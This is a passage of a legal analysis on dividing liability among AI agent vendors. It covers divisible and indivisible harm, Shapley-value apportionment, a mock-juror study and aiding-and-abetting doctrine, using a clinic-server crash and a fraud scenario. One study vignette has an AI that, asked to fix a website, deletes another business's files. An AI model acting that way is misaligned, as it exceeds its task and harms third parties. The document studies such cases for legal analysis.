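A single percentage for the whole loss can make a party pay for harm it had no part in. Suppose the clinic's crash spoils $90,000 of vaccines in the first hour. Z is careless only in that its agents keep retrying, which delays the restart until another $30,000 of hardier vaccines spoils. X and Y should split the first $90,000. All three should share the $30,000, since there would have been nothing to retry without the crash. If the parties are equally at fault at each stage, X and Y bear $55,000 each and Z bears $10,000. But if the jury gives each vendor a third of the total, Z bears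 $40,000, more than the entire loss it helped to cause.

### Who must prove that a loss is divisible

A defendant that can show which part of a loss it caused owes only that part, even where joint and several liability would otherwise apply. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal when another wrongdoer can't pay.

American courts generally place the burden of proof on the defendant who wants the loss divided. *Avoiding Apportionment in Favor of Joint & Several Liabilities*, a critical account on the legal blog Schachtman Law, describes how claimants once had to show each defendant's share before courts moved that burden to the defendants. The reason is much the same as in the Texas lake case, where the landowner couldn't trace the salt. The modern rule can be hard on a defendant who played a small part but kept no records.

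The defendant needs only a "reasonable basis" for dividing the harm, not an exact measurement. But judges seldom found one in toxic waste cases, according to Guo's *Reasonable Bases for Apportioning Harm under CERCLA* (2010). CERCLA is the federal statute that makes owners and polluters pay to clean up contaminated land. Guo thought the US Supreme Court had made division easier in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), which is also the best-known example of how a court can calculate the shares.

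### Nine per cent of a polluted site

An agricultural chemical distributor operated in Arvin, California, from 1960 until it became insolvent in 1989. It began on 3.8 acres of its own land and in 1975 expanded onto 0.9 acres that two railway companies owned. Chemicals spilled throughout those years and reached the groundwater. By 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the site, and they wanted the railways to pay all of it.

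The trial judge found that the contamination was a single but divisible harm. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, he used three figures to divide it.

| Factor | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 19% | The railways owned 0.9 of the site's 4.7 acres |
| Time | 45% | The distributor leased their land for 13 years of its operation |
| Type of chemical | 66% | Only two of the three chemicals needed cleaning up because of spills on the railways' land, and those two accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination |

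Multiplying them gives

0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.056

The judge rounded this up to 6%, then raised it by half, to 9%, to allow for errors. On $8 million, the railways would owe $720,000. An appeals court rejected the division because the evidence was too thin, and would have held the railways liable for the full amount.

The Supreme Court restored the 9% share by eight votes to one. It accepted that most of the pollution came from an unlined pond and sump far from the railways' land, and that spills on their land had contributed no more than a tenth of the total. It conceded that the figure for the chemicals had less support, but thought this harmless because area and time alone would have given about 9%, and the allowance for errors had cancelled out the reduction for the chemicals.

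The calculation is still rough because it treats every acre as equally dirty in every year, although the distributor did most of its mixing and loading on its own land. It also treats the site as if it had covered 4.7 acres from the start. Multiplying each parcel's acres by its years in use gives the railways' land 11.7 of about 122 acre-years, or 9.6%, whereas multiplying the judge's first two figures gives 8.6%. Mugdan (2010), an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, criticised the equation in *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic*. One percentage point of $8 million is $80,000, which is small compared with the difference between paying 9% and paying everything.

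The federal government's more serious objection was that the trial judge had measured how much pollution came from each piece of land, but not what the clean-up would have cost if only the railways' land had been polluted. Cleaning up half the pollution may cost much more than half the total, for instance if any contamination requires the same wells and pumps. Justice Ginsburg, who dissented, was troubled by how the judge had reached his figure. The railways had denied all responsibility and neither side had offered a useful way to divide the cost, so he had worked one out alone. She would have sent the case back so that all the parties could respond to his method.

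X might conclude from this that it should propose its own division. Its lawyers would point out that the clinic's log, which records 720, 360 and 120 requests, is far better evidence than acres and years. But the request counts don't show how to divide the loss of the vaccines, which is what the clinic is claiming for. X's agents alone would have caused no loss, and neither would Y's or Z's. Pollution usually gets worse with each gallon, so the harms that each polluter would have caused alone add up to roughly the total. For the clinic, that sum is zero, which strongly suggests that the $120,000 loss is indivisible.

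The log's precision does not by itself justify dividing the loss. The Supreme Court has quoted the older Restatement, under which courts refuse to make "an arbitrary apportionment for its own sake". It also noted that fairness has no place in dividing a harm by cause. Fairness matters only when liable parties later seek contribution from one another. Even if it seems fair for Z to owe only a tenth of the loss, that does not show that Z caused only a tenth of it.

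### Dust, asbestos and solvent in English cases

English courts distinguished divisible from indivisible harm mostly in cases about industrial disease. Deka Chambers' *Indivisible Injury and the Material Contribution Test* (2023) explains that a disease is divisible if a larger dose makes it worse, and indivisible if the dose affects only whether a person gets it.

The steelworker in *Bonnington* recovered in full, although his employer was at fault for only some of the dust. Judges today would regard his disease as a standard example of divisible harm, because more dust does more damage. But according to *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, the House of Lords had to decide only whether the dust for which the employer was at fault was a cause. Nobody asked it to reduce the damages, so the case is poor evidence that an employer should pay for all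 of a divisible disease.

The Court of Appeal faced that question in *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000). Mr Holtby developed asbestosis, which also worsens with exposure, after working with asbestos for several employers. He had spent about half that time with the defendant. The trial judge reduced his damages by 25%, not 50%, to avoid being unfair to him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. Most of the judges thought a claimant had to prove how much of the disability the defendant was responsible for, although a court could make a broad estimate. Lord Justice Clarke would have put the burden of proof on the employer. An English claimant with a divisible loss is therefore in a weaker position than an American one, but a generous estimate can make up much of the difference.

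In *Holmes v Poeton* (2023), Mr Holmes had cleaned engineering parts with a toxic solvent at work and later developed Parkinson's disease, which was treated as indivisible. The Court of Appeal held that an employer who materially contributes to such a disease can be liable for all of it, even if the worker might have become ill anyway. Mr Holmes still lost because, as Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) points out, a claimant must first prove that the substance can cause the disease, and the science on the solvent was too uncertain. The clinic would find this step easier, since an expert can send 1,200 requests to a copy of the server and observe the result.

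Lord Justice Stuart-Smith explained his reasoning with a simplified model that closely resembles the clinic's server. Suppose a person has 100 units of a certain kind of brain cell and develops Parkinson's once 70 are gone. A court could easily find that the solvent had materially contributed if it destroyed 35 units, but the answer isn't obvious if it destroyed one. Z's 120 requests used 12% of the server's capacity, equivalent to about eight of the 70 units, so Z would fall between the two examples.

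*A Source of Material Confusion* criticises this approach because it could make a defendant pay for an entire disease when nobody knows which loss of cells triggered it. The court itself saw difficulties with full liability where several wrongdoers contribute, or where the combined contributions were more than enough to cause the harm. It left both questions for a case that raised them, as the clinic's case would.

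### Deleted files, leaks, outages and trades

No court has decided whether the losses that AI agents commonly cause can be divided. The cases on pollution and disease suggest that the answer should depend on how the damage happened, so the same kind of incident can cause a divisible loss in one case and an indivisible loss in another.

| Harm | Probably divisible | Probably indivisible |
|---|---|---|
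| Deleted data | Two agents delete different files, and a log shows which | One agent deletes the live copy and another deletes the only backup |
| Leaked data | Each agent exposes different customers' records | Two agents each reveal part of a password, and a thief needs both parts |
| Outage | One agent's traffic adds an hour to an outage that others began | Many agents' traffic together crashes the server |
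| Trading loss | Each agent makes its own unauthorised purchases from one account | Several agents' sales push a price low enough to trigger a forced sale |

The loss from deleted files is often the easiest to divide because each file has its own replacement cost. But if a business needs both its customer list and its order book to operate, losing either may stop it for a week. That week's lost profit cannot be divided between the two deletions, although the cost of rebuilding the files still can. PocketOS's case was simpler in this respect because one command deleted everything.

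Harm from leaks is harder to divide because copies of the same information don't do equal damage. If two agents send a company's secret formula to the same competitor on the same day, the second copy may do no further harm, but if it goes to a different competitor, the company may lose another customer. Splitting the harm equally because each agent sent half the copies would repeat the mistake of dividing the clinic's vaccines by requests.

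Exchanges record every order, and these records work well for dividing losses from purchases that an agent should never have made, but less well when agents affect the price. An order to sell 1,000 shares has little effect in a busy market and much more after other agents have already sold 50,000. Each agent's apparent share of the loss would then depend on when its sale arrived, even if the agents had behaved identically.

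### Six orders of arrival

For an indivisible loss, a court needs another way to set the shares. The simplest is to set them in proportion to load. X sent 60% of the requests, Y 30% and Z 10%, so they would bear $72,000, $36,000 and $12,000. These percentages match the percentages of fault in the earlier example about Y's insolvency, but a court that looked at fault could easily choose different ones.

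The Shapley value is a more elaborate method from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint gain or cost. To calculate it, suppose the parties join one at a time, and charge each with the extra loss that occurs when it joins. A party's share is the average of its charges over every possible order. In each order of the clinic example, the vendor whose requests take the total above 1,000 is charged the full $120,000.

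| Order of joining | Total after each joins | Whose requests crash the server |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 720, 1,080, 1,200 | Y |
| X, Z, Y | 720, 840, 1,200 | Y |
| Y, X, Z | 360, 1,080, 1,200 | X |
| Y, Z, X | 360, 480, 1,200 | X |
| Z, X, Y | 120, 840, 1,200 | Y |
| Z, Y, X | 120, 480, 1,200 | X |

X crashes the server in three of the six orders, Y in the other three and Z in none. X and Y therefore bear $60,000 each, and Z bears nothing. The general formula for party *i* is

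SVᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here n is the number of parties, S is any group that includes *i*, s is the size of that group, and v(S) is the loss the group would have caused without the others. Adding X causes the loss in only two cases, when X joins Y (weight 1/6) and when X joins Y and Z (weight 1/3). The weights add up to one half, so X's share of the $120,000 loss is $60,000.

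Ferey and Dehez's second article, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), applies the method to harms that had more causes than were needed to produce them. It argues that the method's four mathematical properties are also good legal principles. The shares add up to the whole loss. A party that never makes a difference pays nothing, and parties with the same effect pay the same amount. If a case involves two separate losses, each party's total is the same whether the losses are divided separately or together. No other method has all four properties. Economists have also defended the Shapley value on grounds of deterrence. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that both the Shapley value and the sufficient-set test give injurers the right incentives, and prefers the Shapley value partly because of properties like these.

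But the method doesn't determine who counts as a party. If the parties are the forty agents, they all have the same effect, so each must bear $3,000. X's 24 agents then account for $72,000, Y's twelve for $36,000 and Z's four for $12,000, as under the load method. The two sets of figures differ only because one treats each vendor as a single party. So once a court has decided, when dealing with causation, whether to group the agents by vendor, it has largely decided which figures to use.

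Adding a single agent can also change the shares abruptly. If Z had supplied nine agents instead of four, it would still bear nothing, because X and Z together would send only 990 requests. With ten agents, they would send 1,020, so X could crash the server with either Y or Z. Ferey and Dehez analyse the same pattern in an example about three firms that poison a salmon pond, and find that the largest bears two-thirds and the others a sixth each. In the clinic's case, X would bear $80,000 and Y and Z $20,000 each. Z's tenth agent would thus raise X's and Z's shares by $20,000 each and reduce Y's by $40,000, although Y had done nothing differently.

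### Which shares fit legal ideas of fault

The six orders above count all the requests as harmful conduct, but negligence law imposes liability only for carelessness. Ferey and Dehez's definition allows for this because it compares what happened with what would have happened if some of the parties had not acted wrongfully. The court therefore needs to know how many requests X and Y would each have sent if they had been careful. Suppose, as before, that Z was not careless and that a careful Y would have sent 250 requests.

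| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | $72,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 |
| Shapley value, counting all requests by vendor | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Shapley value, counting only carelessness, if a careful X would have sent 600 requests | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Shapley value, counting only carelessness, if a careful X would have spread its requests over ten minutes | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |

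In the third row, either vendor's carelessness was enough by itself to crash the server, so they share the loss equally. In the fourth, only X's carelessness was enough by itself, so Y bears nothing, although it behaved exactly as it did in the third row. Unlike the load method, this result fits the principle that a party shouldn't pay for carelessness that made no difference.

None of these figures measures how careless anyone was. The Restatement on apportionment lists two kinds of factor for setting shares. One is the nature of the conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is how strongly the conduct was connected with the harm. If X had a dashboard showing its burst and Y had none, X's conduct was worse even if both were equally necessary to the crash. A jury might then assign 70% of the fault to X ($84,000), 25% to Y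 ($30,000) and 5% to a slightly careless Z ($6,000).

Ferey and Dehez accept that fault may justify unequal shares, and they account for it with weights. If X is three times as much to blame as Y, the weights are 75% and 25%, and the two vendors bear $90,000 and $30,000. They show that the court in *Webb* unknowingly reached the same result as their weighted formula. But *Webb* was easy to model because the injuries came one after the other. For such cases, they defend a limit under which no party pays more than the loss it added. This limit cannot be met when more agents acted than were needed to cause the loss. If each of the forty agents is a party, none added any loss, so any division makes at least one party pay more than it added.

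The load method is easier for a jury to understand and gives each vendor a reason to send fewer requests, but it doesn't account for how careful a vendor was. If X had spaced out its requests as well as anyone reasonably could, its 60% share of the traffic would not be evidence of fault. The log is probably best used as evidence of how strongly each vendor's conduct was connected with the crash. The Shapley value is more useful for checking whether a vendor's carelessness could have changed anything. Neither can replace a judgment about what each vendor knew and could have done, which in an American trial the jury often makes.

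### Where mock jurors put the blame

In the November 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people set these percentages when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and taught them a simplified version of negligence law. Each participant judged two of four invented cases in which a victim sued an AI's user and the company that developed and deployed the AI. The loss was always $100,000.

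| Case | What happened | Judgments that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan faked an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them AI, and a scammer used a recording to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with kidney disease fasted on a friend's advice and ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's novel to an AI, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
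| Data loss | An AI asked to fix a restaurant's website deleted another business's files from a shared server | 37.1% |

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that an AI can't legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could change their answers while a calculator showed the result.

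About 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. This was much more common in the two cases where the AI's output or actions had clearly contributed to the harm. Some participants saw the AI as partly independent. One assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting business data without checking, and didn't blame its deployer separately. Participants who saw AI systems as more humanlike were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI.

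Three participants gave identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase but moved the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the deployer's share is 55%, the deployer bears all of the AI's fault. At 47%, the AI's fault is spread across the other parties in proportion to their original shares. At 30%, the deployer's share falls below its original level and the victim's more than doubles, so the victim could recover at most $75,000 instead of $90,000.

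Nguyen and colleagues measured these shifts in two ways. The first counts blame as "leaking" whenever the deployer absorbs less than the AI's full share, ignoring small differences. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), going only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. The second counts only shifts beyond what proportional scaling would produce. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), going only to the user in 13, only to the victim in 10 and to both in 3.

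The lower figure is better evidence that people actively moved blame away from the company, because people naturally scale up the remaining shares when one party is removed from a list. The higher figure matters if the law treats an AI's conduct as its deployer's own. Courts already add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% on an employee and 45% on the employer. The combined 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer was liable for the whole award. If jurors never assign a percentage to the AI, a court has nothing to add to the deployer's share. The court could avoid this by asking jurors to judge the AI's conduct as part of the deployer's from the start.

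Telling participants the liability rule had little effect. Two-thirds learned a rule with a threshold, such as one that makes a deployer liable for the full award if it has at least 51% of the fault. The rest learned rules without thresholds. Only 10 of 258 judgments in the first group moved across the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the second. Across the four threshold rules, learning the rule raised the chance of a result that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four had a statistically significant effect on its own.

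The few people who crossed a threshold rarely mentioned money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, and explained this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though this wasn't in the case. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover, and gave much the same reasons as before. These answers suggest that jurors can adjust a percentage to reach a result they want, but there are too few to show how often this would happen in court. The effect of the 51% rule could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly negative to almost 15 points.

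Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about a trial. Participants worked alone, without lawyers or fellow jurors to persuade them. The survey reminded them of their earlier answers, which may have discouraged changes. No comparison group kept the option of blaming the AI in the second phase, so the experiment can't show how much people would have changed their minds anyway. It is also limited as evidence about the rule that makes any deployer with some fault liable for everything, because the deployer in both cases hadn't contributed to the harm. The result is better evidence of whether people will blame an innocent company than of how they treat a slightly careless one.

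The experiment also compared the percentages with participants' yes-or-no answers about whether each party had caused the harm and could or should have prevented it. In the second phase, a party with more of these grounds for blame received at least as much fault as one with fewer in 84% of comparisons. But when a participant saw the same grounds for blaming two parties, the two shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Participants ranked the parties' blame much more consistently than they measured the differences. For X and Y, the exact percentage could determine whether X passed a 50% threshold and had to cover an insolvent vendor's share.

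Every case had a single AI system and a single deployer, so no participant had to choose among X, Y and Z. People might divide fault among several vendors equally or by size, as the load method does. They might also blame the best-known company, or move more blame to the clinic because no vendor stands out. A simple experiment with three vendors and the clinic's log could test this.

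## What a party must know to be liable for helping

When a jury divides fault by percentage, each party's share normally reflects its own conduct. A claimant may also try to hold a company liable for someone else's wrong because the company helped that person commit it. This claim can be attractive after an agent has done harm, because the person who misused the agent may have no money or be impossible to find, while the vendor can be found and may be insured.

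### Three routes to a helper's liability

American courts often start from section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1979. The section describes three ways a helper can become liable.

| Route | What makes the helper liable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common design | It joined a shared plan, and another party committed a tort in carrying out the plan | Two drivers agree to race on a public road, and one hits a pedestrian |
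| Knowing assistance | It knew that the other party's conduct was a breach of duty, and gave substantial help or encouragement | A bystander hands more stones to a man who is smashing shop windows |
| Assistance in breach of duty | It gave substantial help, and its own conduct breached a duty to the victim | A garage lends a car with bad brakes to a driver who speeds and can't stop |

Yao cites this section as an example of how courts already deal with people who act together. But however much a helper knows, it is liable for assistance only if somebody else committed a wrong. This rules out this kind of liability in many of the cases that matter here, because every step is lawful. The forty patients did nothing wrong by asking for appointments, so X can't be liable for helping them. If Y carelessly let its requests bunch together, Y did commit a wrong, but X didn't help Y send them.

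Common design doesn't fit the clinic's case either, because X, Y and Z had no plan together. Even if their agents had agreed to visit at eight o'clock, they wouldn't have agreed to crash a server, and a court might doubt that software can commit its vendor to a plan no employee knows about. The clinic would gain little by arguing that X gave assistance in breach of its own duty, because proving that X breached a duty and helped cause the crash would already prove most of an ordinary negligence claim.

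### The burglar's bookkeeper

The leading American decision on knowing assistance is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch went out in the evenings and came home with antiques, jewellery and silver, and he melted down some of the metal in a garage furnace. Linda Hamilton lived with him for five years. She typed his letters to buyers, kept his accounts and deposited the payments, and her records showed sales but no purchases. In 1980 Michael Halberstam came home and found Welch burgling his house, and Welch shot him dead. A federal appeals court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she wasn't there and had no part in any plan to kill.

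The court asked whether Welch had committed a wrong that caused the injury, whether Hamilton was generally aware of her role in something unlawful, and whether she had knowingly and substantially assisted that wrong. It was enough that she knew Welch was committing some kind of property crime at night, even if she didn't know about that particular burglary, because violence was a foreseeable result of such crime.

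In 2016 Congress allowed victims of terrorism to sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to an attack. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, Congress named *Halberstam*, a case about a burglar's accounts, as the proper legal framework for these claims. *Halberstam* therefore became the starting point for a lawsuit against Twitter.

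### General knowledge of misuse

In 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Alassaf's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The family alleged that ISIS used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this and failed to stop it.

The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and used the six *Halberstam* factors to decide that a failure to act wasn't substantial assistance (Willamette Law Online, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023).

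| Factor | Linda Hamilton | The social-media companies |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong assisted | A long series of burglaries, which needed someone to turn goods into money | One attack, with no allegation that the gunman used the platforms to plan it |
| Amount of help | Letters, accounts and banking for the whole business | The same service that everyone else received |
| Presence at the time | Absent | Absent |
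| Relationship to the wrongdoer | Lived with him | Distant |
| State of mind | Knew of the unlawful business and wanted it to succeed | Knew that ISIS supporters were among their users, but did not seek to help them |
| Duration | Five years | Years, but without any special treatment |

The family also pointed out that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS's posts. The court thought the algorithms matched all kinds of content with users likely to want it and gave ISIS no special help. An agent's vendor would have more trouble relying on this reasoning, because an agent can do much of a wrongdoer's work itself.

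Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers in 2021 over guns that traffickers bought and passed to drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most claims over criminal misuse, but not if they knowingly broke a gun law, for instance by aiding an illegal sale. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to control how dealers sold their guns, and designed some models to appeal to cartels, such as a pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

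All nine justices rejected the claim. They had little doubt that some dealers sold illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico hadn't named the dealers or identified particular illegal sales. The manufacturers sold to independent wholesalers, which put them two levels above the people who dealt with traffickers, and they treated every dealer alike. The court said a claim about a broad category of crimes would need "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" assistance. Failing to supervise independent dealers didn't meet that standard, even if a responsible company would have supervised them.

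The justices contrasted the manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, 300 times as much morphine over a year, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. It also gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more. A vendor might be in a similar position if its safety team had flagged an account for fraud and its sales team then offered that customer a bulk discount.

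These decisions don't settle what every state court must do. The gun case applied criminal aiding-and-abetting law, which requires that the helper want the crime to succeed, whereas section 876 requires that the helper know of a breach of duty. Boyden (2025), a law professor who filed a brief in a later copyright case, argued that knowledge is the right mental state for civil liability. In a separate opinion in the gun case, Justice Jackson described the manufacturers' practices as "lawful on their own" but left open whether they might be enough for liability under other statutes or the common law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) adds that the statute prevented Mexico from relying on negligence alone, a barrier the clinic doesn't face.

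### Notices about particular accounts

In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case against Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. Cox had received far more specific warnings. According to the Court, it knows which account uses an internet address but can't tell who in a household is online.

Record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices over two years about accounts that were sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy and closed only 32 accounts for repeated infringement, while closing hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

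The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict in *Cox v. Sony*. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. The copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Continuing to serve a known infringer isn't enough to prove intent.

Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept the ordinary law on aiding and abetting. They accepted that a court can sometimes infer intent when a helper goes ahead knowing that harm is substantially certain. MSK's *Muddied Harbors* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Justice Sotomayor found no such intent because the notices identified shared internet addresses rather than the individuals who had infringed. A vendor of AI agents often has much better information. It may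 know which account gave an instruction and what the agent did next, so this reason for excusing Cox would help it less.

Ochoa criticises the majority for treating products and services alike. The maker of a video recorder loses contact with its customers after the sale, but an internet provider can cut off a customer at any time. Most agent vendors can do the same, so if the criticism is right, it applies to them too.

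*Cox* is strong authority on copyright but much weaker on negligence or section 876, because the majority relied on earlier copyright cases and on the lack of an express rule about helpers in the Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the decision will make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for what users do with their tools. Defendants in other kinds of cases will cite it too, but a state court deciding who should pay for a fraud or a crashed server doesn't have to follow it.

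### Common design in England

Under English law, knowingly helping someone do wrong isn't enough to make the helper liable. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), Amstrad sold cassette recorders that could copy tapes at high speed, and it knew that many buyers would copy music illegally. The House of Lords held that Amstrad wasn't liable for the illegal copying because it had no common design with its customers.

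In *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered how much a helper must contribute to be liable. In 2010 a conservation group attacked a company's tuna cages in the Mediterranean and released the fish. The company also sued the group's British charity, which had raised £1,730 for the campaign and helped recruit volunteers. The judges agreed that a helper is liable if it assists a tort as part of a common design and its help is more than trivial. By three votes to two, they let stand the trial judge's finding that the charity's help had been too slight.

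In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a brother and sister were directors of a company that infringed the "Beverly Hills Polo Club" trade marks by selling clothes under the name "Santa Monica Polo Club". The company was liable whether or not it knew it was infringing. The court held that the directors were not liable as helpers, because nobody had shown that they knew the essential facts that made the sales wrongful.

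The distinction would matter if Parliament made vendors of AI agents strictly liable. Someone who only helped a vendor, such as a director or a supplier, could still defend a claim for helping by showing that they didn't know the essential facts.

### Three companies and a fraudulent customer

Suppose a customer wants to use an agent to commit fraud. He tells it to find people who are having building work done and send each an invoice with his own bank details. The orchestrating vendor's agent divides the job, a developer's model writes polite invoices, and another company's tool emails them. Every message looks ordinary and stays within the tool's sending limits. Unlike the patients, this customer has committed a wrong that others could assist.

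| What the company knows | Model developer | Email-tool provider | Orchestrating vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some customers commit fraud | Not liable for assistance, but should test for obvious misuse | Not liable for assistance, but should have ordinary sending limits | Not liable for assistance, but should consider what a whole task adds up to |
| Forty reports of fake invoices in six months, from different accounts | Assistance unlikely, but ignoring an easy safeguard looks careless | Assistance unlikely, but should check bulk invoices from new accounts | Assistance unlikely, but has the best view of the pattern and so the weakest excuse for missing it |
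| A bank's warning that names this customer and includes evidence | Weak assistance claim if it can see only the vendor's account, though it should pass the warning on | Arguable assistance claim if it keeps sending his emails | Strongest assistance claim if its agent keeps running his scheme |

The forty reports show that fraud is common, but they don't identify the next customer who will commit it, so they are much weaker evidence of assistance than their number suggests. Mexico's claim against the gun manufacturers failed partly for this reason. The developer can also compare itself with those manufacturers because it too reaches the customer through another company.

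The reports are much better evidence of negligence, because they show a danger that the company could reduce without knowing who was responsible. But the people who paid the invoices lost only money, and the economic loss rule may defeat their negligence claims. That rule doesn't protect someone who commits fraud, so a claim for helping with fraud can succeed where a negligence claim fails. Victims of financial crime often sue banks on this basis.

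California's law on such claims is more favourable to victims than *Twitter* might suggest. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a state appeals court accepted that ordinary banking services could be substantial assistance if the bank actually knew it was helping a customer commit a specific wrong. The claim failed because the claimant hadn't properly alleged such knowledge. If a court applied the same rule to the orchestrating vendor, the bank's warning could be decisive. The vendor could be liable even if it hadn't given the customer a discount or any other special treatment.

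The vendor would answer that its relationship with the customer was as distant as Twitter's with its users, since he received the same service as everyone else. The claimants would argue that the vendor gave more help than Twitter did. Twitter carried messages that ISIS supporters had written, whereas the vendor's agent chose the victims and had each invoice written and sent. Of the *Halberstam* factors, the amount of help supports the claimants most strongly, and the vendor's relationship with the customer supports them least. No court appears to have decided between these arguments in a case about AI agents.

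### A warning before the server fails

In another version of the clinic's story, X has a warning. On Monday the clinic's technician emails X to say that X's agents have slowed the server on three recent mornings. The technician explains that the server fails above 1,000 requests a minute and also controls the vaccine refrigerator. An engineer at X reads the email, puts it on a list for the following week and changes nothing. On Wednesday the forty agents crash the server.

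The email makes a negligence claim much easier. X knew from it that a crash might spoil $120,000 of vaccines, and could have spread out its requests for $1 a morning. If the email should have led X to put the chance of a crash at one in twenty, the expected loss was $6,000. X also can't argue that harm involving a refrigerator was unforeseeable. Its failure to spread out the requests was a but-for cause of the crash.

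The same email adds almost nothing to a claim for knowing assistance, because the danger X learned about from it came from ordinary requests, none of which was wrongful. X may have been grossly careless without having helped anyone commit a tort.

That would change if the technician had named a customer who was using X's agents to crash the server after a quarrel over a bill. The customer would be committing a wrong, and X would be knowingly supplying the means. The clinic could then sue X both for its own carelessness and for helping the customer. The claim for helping could also cover harm the customer did partly through another vendor's agents, as long as that harm was part of the wrong X had assisted.

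Much depends on what the warning says and who receives it. A complaint that "your bots are a nuisance" would give X little information about the likely harm. A warning sent only to X would not inform Y and Z. If Z had received a copy and done nothing, it would look careless too, but spreading out its 120 requests would not have been enough to protect the server.

The email could also reduce the clinic's damages. It proves that the clinic knew by Monday that its server was in danger, and the clinic still left the refrigerator connected for two more days. A jury that would have assigned the clinic a quarter of the fault might now assign it more, unless the clinic had no quick way to move the controls.

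### When only software saw the facts

Suppose instead that the technician sent no email, but the server sent X's agents error messages every morning, and X's software stored them without any employee reading them. A negligence claim can deal with this fairly easily, because it can rest on what a reasonable company would have discovered. Liability for knowing assistance usually requires actual knowledge, so a court would have to decide whether X knew what the messages said even though no employee had read them.

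The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in a contract case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using software. B2C2's programmer had set the software to quote an emergency price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, if there were too few orders to calculate a price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left very few orders on its exchange, and its system automatically bought around 309 ether for customers' accounts at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the usual price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

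Quoine argued that the contracts weren't binding because B2C2 had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software, and at anything he learned before the trades. They found that he hadn't set the emergency price to exploit a mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have allowed Quoine to reverse them.

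The majority's approach suits software that follows fixed rules, because its programmer can know in advance what it will do, but the programmer of an agent built on a language model often can't. If courts considered only what the programmer knew, a company could seem to know less as its agents did more by themselves. Lord Mance's approach avoids this, but it depends on what someone would have realised, which is closer to negligence than to actual knowledge.

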